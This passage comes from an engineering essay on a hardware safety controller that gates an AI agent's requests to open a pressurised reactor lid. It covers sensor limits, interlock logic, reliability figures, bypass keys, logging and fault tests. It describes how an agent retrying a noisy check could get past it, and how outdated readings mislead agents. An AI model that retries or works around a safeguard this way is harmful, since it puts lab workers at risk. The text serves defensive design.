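| Pressure below 0.03 bar above atmospheric | A log line that reads "vented" | Two pressure sensors in the vessel wall | 1 s | Vent open, feeds shut | Lid locked, heater off, feeds shut, vent open |
| Contents below 40 °C | The last tool reply, or the time since cooling began | One probe in the liquid, one at the wall | 20 s | Heater power cut | Lid locked, heater off, cooling on |
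| Stirrer stopped | The reply "OK" to a stop command | Two rotation sensors on the shaft | 1 s | Motor power cut | Lid locked, stirrer left as it is |
| Nobody in the enclosure | No message from a colleague, or an old camera image | Entry key in its slot, and a floor scanner | 0.1 s | Enclosure door locked | Lid locked, arm stopped |

The pressure limit comes from the weight of the lid. At 0.03 bar, the gas pushes up with about 94 newtons, slightly less than the lid weighs, so it cannot throw the lid. A gauge that is wrong by 0.1 bar could hide a force of 314 newtons, equal to the weight of 32 kilograms. CSB cites an industry standard that warns against relying on gauges because they reliably show that pressure is present, but only an open vent confirms that it has gone. Priorclave's *Tactrol 2 Control Panel Door Opening* (2019), a manufacturer's sheet for a laboratory autoclave, likewise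 describes the gauge on the front as "for indication ONLY".

A temperature probe's position matters as much as its accuracy. At Augusta, a solid layer 3 to 5 inches thick insulated a core that was probably still molten, so a probe on the wall would have read too low. *Safety requirements for autoclaves*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive published in 2012 after two deaths, advises placing sensors where the vessel should stay hottest. The controller therefore uses the higher of its two temperature readings.

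A rotation sensor produces no pulses when the shaft is stationary or when the sensor is unplugged. So that the controller can tell these apart, each sensor also sends a regular signal that it is working, and the controller requires the sensor to have detected rotation earlier in the same run.

Anyone who enters the enclosure takes the entry key, and the lid cannot open until the key is back. The scanner is there to detect anyone who follows a colleague in without a key. A handle inside the enclosure always opens the door and stops the arm, whose brakes clamp when it loses power.

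The safe states differ because turning everything off can be dangerous. Stopping the stirrer during a reaction could let a hot spot form. Keeping the lid shut is not enough either, since the Augusta tank became dangerous while closed. HSE expects an automated autoclave to close its inlet valves and open its exhaust valves when it enters the safe state. A refusal to open the lid must never block venting or cooling.

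### How old a reading may be

The age limits come from the formula used earlier for the hotplate. Suppose the pressure sensors read 0.01 bar, may be off by 0.01 bar, and the pressure can rise by at most 0.005 bar a second if the vent blocks. With a reading 1 second old and a lock that takes half a second to move, the pressure could be:

```
0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.0275 bar
```

This is just below the limit of 0.03. If 10 seconds passed instead of 1.5, the pressure could be 0.07 bar, enough to lift the lid with 12 kilograms of force to spare. Temperature changes more slowly. If the probes read 35 °C with an error of up to 2 °C, and a heater stuck on adds 0.1 °C a second, the contents reach 40 °C after 30 seconds at the earliest, so the table's 20 seconds leaves some margin. If the mixture could suddenly heat itself, no heating rate is safe to assume, and the agent should not open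 the reactor at all.

A language model is too slow to meet the pressure limit. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same gap between reading a state and acting on it in agents that operate web pages, where one step of reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds and the page can change during that time. All 10 agents tested acted on outdated pages in at least some cases. Warning one of the agents about this in its instructions made no measurable difference. When a program checked for changes immediately before each action, the gap shrank to about 0.13 seconds and the agent made none of these errors in 14 test cases, each run 10 times. On the reactor, the pressure could rise by 0.025 to 0.075 bar in 5 to 15 seconds, but by less than 0.001 bar in 0.13 seconds.

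The controller must count a reading's age from when it was measured, because a message that has just arrived can carry an old value. It must also match each reply to its request. Möller and colleagues ran experiments one at a time on their droplet robot because its replies had no identifiers, so the software could have assigned a late reply to the wrong experiment. In this design, the controller sends a new number with each query, and the sensor must return that number with its reply.

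### From request to release

The controller's logic for one opening is:

```
The lid lock has no power, and so stays locked, unless line 9 or 11 powers it.

REQUEST    1  receive the reactor, run number and expiry time
           2  refuse if any is missing, wrong or expired
READ       3  take new readings of all four conditions
           4  if one is missing or too old, go to its safe state
           5  if one is outside its limit, refuse
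HOLD       6  cut heater and stirrer power, shut feeds,
              keep the vent open, lock the enclosure door
RECHECK    7  admit a short pulse of nitrogen;
              both pressure sensors must rise and fall again
           8  read all four again and log the decision;
              if anything fails, keep the lid locked and call a person
ACT        9  power the lock to its first position (lid can rise 3 mm)
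          10  read pressure and the enclosure again;
              if either fails, stop here and call a person
          11  power the lock to its second position; the arm lifts the lid
READBACK  12  read the lid's own position sensor;
              if the result is unclear, report "unknown" and call a person
RELEASE   13  keep every hold until the lid is closed and locked;
              heating then needs a new command
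```

The request includes the run number so that an outdated request fails harmlessly. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, compared ways for agents to specify a change to a file. When the agent gave line numbers and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1 percent of the edits silently corrupted it. When the agent quoted the text to be replaced and the software required an exact, unique match, edits that no longer fitted failed. "Open reactor 2" has the same weakness as a line number, because it remains valid after a colleague has started another run, whereas "Open reactor 2, run 417" would then be rejected. The rule in line 2 about missing fields follows *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), which describes a gate that rejects an incomplete request instead of filling in a default.

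The holds begin only after the first readings pass, so a refusal at line 5 leaves the reaction alone. If the holds came first, an agent that asked too early could ruin a run by causing the controller to cut the heat. The second readings are needed because the state may have changed before the holds took effect.

The nitrogen pulse in line 7 tests the sensors much as an electrician tests a voltage tester on a live source. A sensor whose port is blocked by residue will not show the rise in pressure, and a blocked vent will keep the pressure from falling. One technician at Augusta used an informal version of this test, opening a drain valve and checking whether suction on the vent line drew air in. If it did, the path through the tank was at least partly clear.

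Line 9 is there in case every reading is wrong. Slight pressure can hold a sticking door shut and then blow it open when somebody frees it. HSE's *High temperature textile dyeing machines* therefore recommends a device that breaks the seal or stops the door at 3 millimetres, and the autoclave guidance allows up to 8. The catch that stops the door has to withstand full working pressure, since nobody knows how much pressure remains.

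*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, has a similar sequence: request, lock and read, simulate, test, execute and confirm. It borrows from database transactions, which can be undone if they fail. Escaped gas cannot be put back into the reactor, so this design uses the small first movement instead of an undo.

The readback in line 12 comes from the lid, because a finished arm movement does not prove that the lid moved. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that closes on empty air while the motion controller, the predictive model and the planner all report success.

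### Where the agent's own check belongs

The agent can run its own check before it sends a request:

```
agent's check  →  laboratory server  →  safety controller  →  lid lock

↑

separate sensors
```

This first check avoids requests that would be refused and can use evidence that no permissive covers, such as foam in a camera image or a cooling curve that looks wrong. It can delay an opening but not authorize one. Althoubi's tests on 9,930 computer commands support this division. Two exact checks, for broken syntax and missing programs, caught half of the invalid commands and refused no valid ones. With a less certain check added, based on each program's help text, the checks caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands but refused 10 percent of the valid ones. Althoubi recommends that exact checks block and uncertain ones only warn. On a reactor, where a wrong opening could kill someone,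 a credible warning should also postpone the opening until a person has looked.

The laboratory server can reject malformed requests, but it should not be the final check before the reactor opens. It runs a lot of other software, many people can change it, and it may read pressure from the same record as the agent. HSE says that on automated autoclaves, the circuit that tests for zero pressure before the door opens must be hard-wired and use independent sensors. *Safe-SDL* also places its final layer on dedicated hardware.

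The safety controller can fail, so the lock also has a purely mechanical part. Pressure in the vessel pushes a pin into the lock, and a spring withdraws it when the pressure is gone. The pin is too crude to respond to 0.03 bar, but it would keep the vessel shut at 5 bar even if the controller's output were stuck on.

### What the checks are worth

At 20 openings a day, the agent makes 7,300 requests a year. If it is wrong about the reactor's state once in 200 requests, the safeguard faces about 36 demands a year, far above the one a year that separates low from high demand. The table starts with the case in which all 36 errors concern pressure. Each sensor develops a hidden dangerous failure 0.02 times a year, and technicians test it yearly. The figures use the earlier formula for frequent demands and leave out the nitrogen pulse.

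| Check | Wrong openings a year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 10 days |
| A check that shares the agent's evidence in 30% of its errors | 11 | 33 days |
| One separate sensor | 0.019 | 51 years |
| Two separate sensors with 10% shared failures | 0.0022 | About 440 years |

The check in the second row could be another language model that reads the same log. It catches 70 percent of the errors, which might be a respectable benchmark score, but it still allows a wrong opening about every five weeks. It misses the others even when it is working normally, so a technician has nothing to repair after the first accident, and wrong openings continue at the same rate.

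Putting that check in front of the single sensor adds very little. It cuts the demands from 36 to 11 a year, but at that rate one will usually still occur between the sensor's failure and the yearly test, so the average time between wrong openings rises only from 51 years to 55. Reducing the agent's errors also helps little at first. With a tenth as many errors, the interval would be about 68 years. With a hundredth as many, demands would be rare and the interval would rise to about 300 years.

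The nitrogen pulse is more cost-effective than a second sensor. If it reveals 90 percent of the dangerous failures before each opening, a single sensor would allow a wrong opening about once in 500 years, slightly better than two sensors without the pulse. Two sensors with the pulse could extend the interval to about 5,000 years, provided that the pulse also reveals 90 percent of the failures that affect both sensors. At that level, the lock and the controller would probably be the weakest parts, and the calculation would have to include them.

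The table understates the risk in one respect, because the agent can be wrong about any of the four conditions. If its errors are spread evenly, each condition has about 9 demands a year, which is still enough to find most hidden failures. The design would then allow a wrong opening about once in 14 years with one sensor per condition, and about once in 120 years with two. A designer who calculates the figure for pressure alone would overestimate the safety of the whole design almost fourfold.

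### Refusals and retries

A refusal should include the condition that failed, the reading, its age and the limit. *PUDA* (2026), which describes software for connecting agents to laboratory equipment, recommends returning errors in a structured form that the agent can use to choose its next action. An agent that receives "pressure 0.21 bar, limit 0.03" can vent for longer, but it will probably repeat the same request if it receives only "error".

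As with the learned robot checkers, repeated attempts can defeat the check. If electrical noise makes one reading in 20 low enough to pass while the vessel is under pressure, an agent that asks every 10 seconds has a 64 percent chance of passing the check in just over three minutes. The controller therefore accepts a second request only after the reading that failed has stayed within its limit for one minute. After three refusals in one run, the lid stays locked until a person resets the controller at the reactor. The refusal message includes the earliest time for another request, because an agent that retries blindly can lock itself out. Jiang and colleagues describe the same problem for web pages with time limits.

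An opening that started but whose outcome is unclear needs a stricter rule than a refusal. Nothing has moved after a refusal, but an interrupted opening may have broken the seal and left the lid half free. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking operations with irreversible physical effects so that the software can forbid automatic retries or require a higher level of approval. The reactor's controller never repeats lines 9 to 11 by itself, and a person inspects the lid before any repeat.

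A rise in refusals is a warning, like a rise in trips on the automatically filled tank, but a long period without refusals can be one too. At the assumed error rate, the controller should correctly refuse about three requests a month, and the chance of no refusals in three months is about one in 9,000. If that happens, the agent may have improved, but somebody should test whether the controller can still refuse.

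### False blocks and bypass requests

The design has two sensing devices for each condition, and either one can block an opening. If each device gives a false or missing reading at one opening in 1,000, the eight devices cause about 58 false blocks a year, more than the 36 correct refusals. Four devices, one per condition, would cause about 29. If each false block wastes half an hour, the second set of devices wastes about 15 hours a year but makes wrong openings roughly nine times rarer. That seems worthwhile for a vessel that can kill someone, though perhaps not for one that can only spoil a sample.

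A cautious check can block many more safe actions than this. Althoubi built a cautious editing tool that made only one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but on files that had changed since the agent read them, it completed only 51 percent of single edits, compared with 98 percent for a more permissive method. If an interlock blocked half of all safe requests to open the reactor lid, people would soon look for a way around it.

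They need an official way to proceed when a check cannot be completed. At Augusta, the company's procedure required workers to verify that the tank had no pressure, but did not say what to do when plugged drains made this impossible. Workers had been opening the tank without that verification for years. CSB concluded that a rule to stop and call in management might have led to a redesign long before the accident. ISHN's *CSB: failures, haste caused "fireball" in W.V.* (2011) reports that investigators found a deliberately overridden safety feature and a premature start-up contributed to an explosion that killed two workers at a Bayer CropScience plant in 2008.

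The agent can ask a person for a bypass, but the controller doesn't accept bypasses over the network. The person has to turn a key at the reactor, where a display shows the controller's readings, so that the decision doesn't rest on the agent's summary. Each bypass covers one sensor for one opening and expires after 15 minutes, and nobody can bypass the entry key. The person must also provide a substitute for the bypassed sensor. If a temperature probe has failed, this could be a reading from a portable thermometer. If a pressure sensor has failed, the person could open a manual vent valve and check that gas flows freely through it.

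### What to record

Zhang and colleagues divide each action into six kinds of event: proposal, gate, dispatch, acknowledge, complete and compensate, the last being a corrective step after a failure. Their scheme separates "accepted", which means only that a command has entered the device's queue, from "completed", which requires evidence that the action's end condition holds. For the reactor, a log might contain:

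```
02:14:07.1  proposal     open reactor 2, run 417
02:14:07.3  gate         refused: pressure 0.21 bar, limit 0.03, age 0.1 s
02:26:40.0  proposal     open reactor 2, run 417
02:26:52.3  gate         approved: all four conditions met on recheck
02:26:52.4  dispatch     lock to first position
02:26:52.5  acknowledge  lock accepted the command
02:26:52.8  complete     lid sensor reads 3 mm, pressure 0.00 bar
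```

Every entry also includes its own identifier and the identifiers of the events that led to it. Sensor readings include their unit, calibration version and time of measurement, and the log marks missing or outdated values even if software has replaced them with estimates. An investigator can use this record to tell whether the agent requested a dangerous action, the controller rejected a safe one, or the lock failed to move.

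Zhang and colleagues would send no command until the proposed action and the decision on it are safely stored. This suits opening the lid, which can wait if a disk fails, but venting and cooling should go ahead even if the log is unavailable. Their work is a guide to design rather than evidence that the design works. The basic control software exists, but they have yet to test the gate on hardware, and anyone with high enough access to the current database could alter it.

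### Tests before use

The first tests use water and compressed air at 0.5 bar, with a shield over the lid and nobody in the enclosure. The team induces faults, as in the Carnegie Mellon pilot, but also does so partway through an opening.

| Induced fault | Required result |
|---|---|
| Unplug a pressure sensor while the vessel is at 0.5 bar | "Missing", never 0 bar; vent opens |
| Keep resending a sensor's last message | Safe state once the reading is over 1 second old |
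| Close a small valve between one sensor and the vessel | The nitrogen pulse reveals it; lid stays locked |
| Make one sensor read 0.1 bar too low | The two sensors disagree; lid stays locked |
| Remove the entry key between lines 8 and 9 | Lid stays locked |
| Cut the controller's power with the lid at 3 mm | Catch holds; no movement on restart |
| Put "0.0 bar" in the agent's record while the vessel is at 0.5 bar | Refusal that gives the measured pressure |
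| Send 20 requests in a row | Lockout after the third refusal |

The first test often exposes a simple design error. Many industrial sensors use a current of 4 milliamps to represent zero, so that a broken wire, which carries no current, can be distinguished from an unpressurised vessel. Software that converts any current below 4 milliamps to "0 bar" makes the two indistinguishable.

After the fault tests, the controller runs for about two weeks alongside a technician, who opens the lid by the existing procedure and compares each of the controller's decisions with their own. This gives roughly 300 ordinary openings. If none is wrongly blocked, the true rate of false blocks is probably below 1 percent. Zhang and colleagues would also report how many dangerous actions the gate intercepted, how many violations occurred, and how long the equipment took to reach a safe state after a failure. They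 point out that a period without accidents is weak evidence of safety unless the gate faced real challenges during it.

A test of this length cannot confirm the sensors' failure rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a sensor fails dangerously less than 0.02 times a year would take about 150 sensor-years without such a failure, so the laboratory has to rely on field data from similar sensors in similar chemicals. The yearly proof test should therefore include the blocked port and the unplugged cable, and end with a second person checking that every valve and plug is back in place.

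As in the Simplex architecture, a new version of the agent's model does not require repeating the controller's fault tests, but wrong requests have to be counted again because the figure of 36 demands a year came from the old version. Any change to the controller's program, its sensors or the chemicals in the vessel requires repeating the fault tests.
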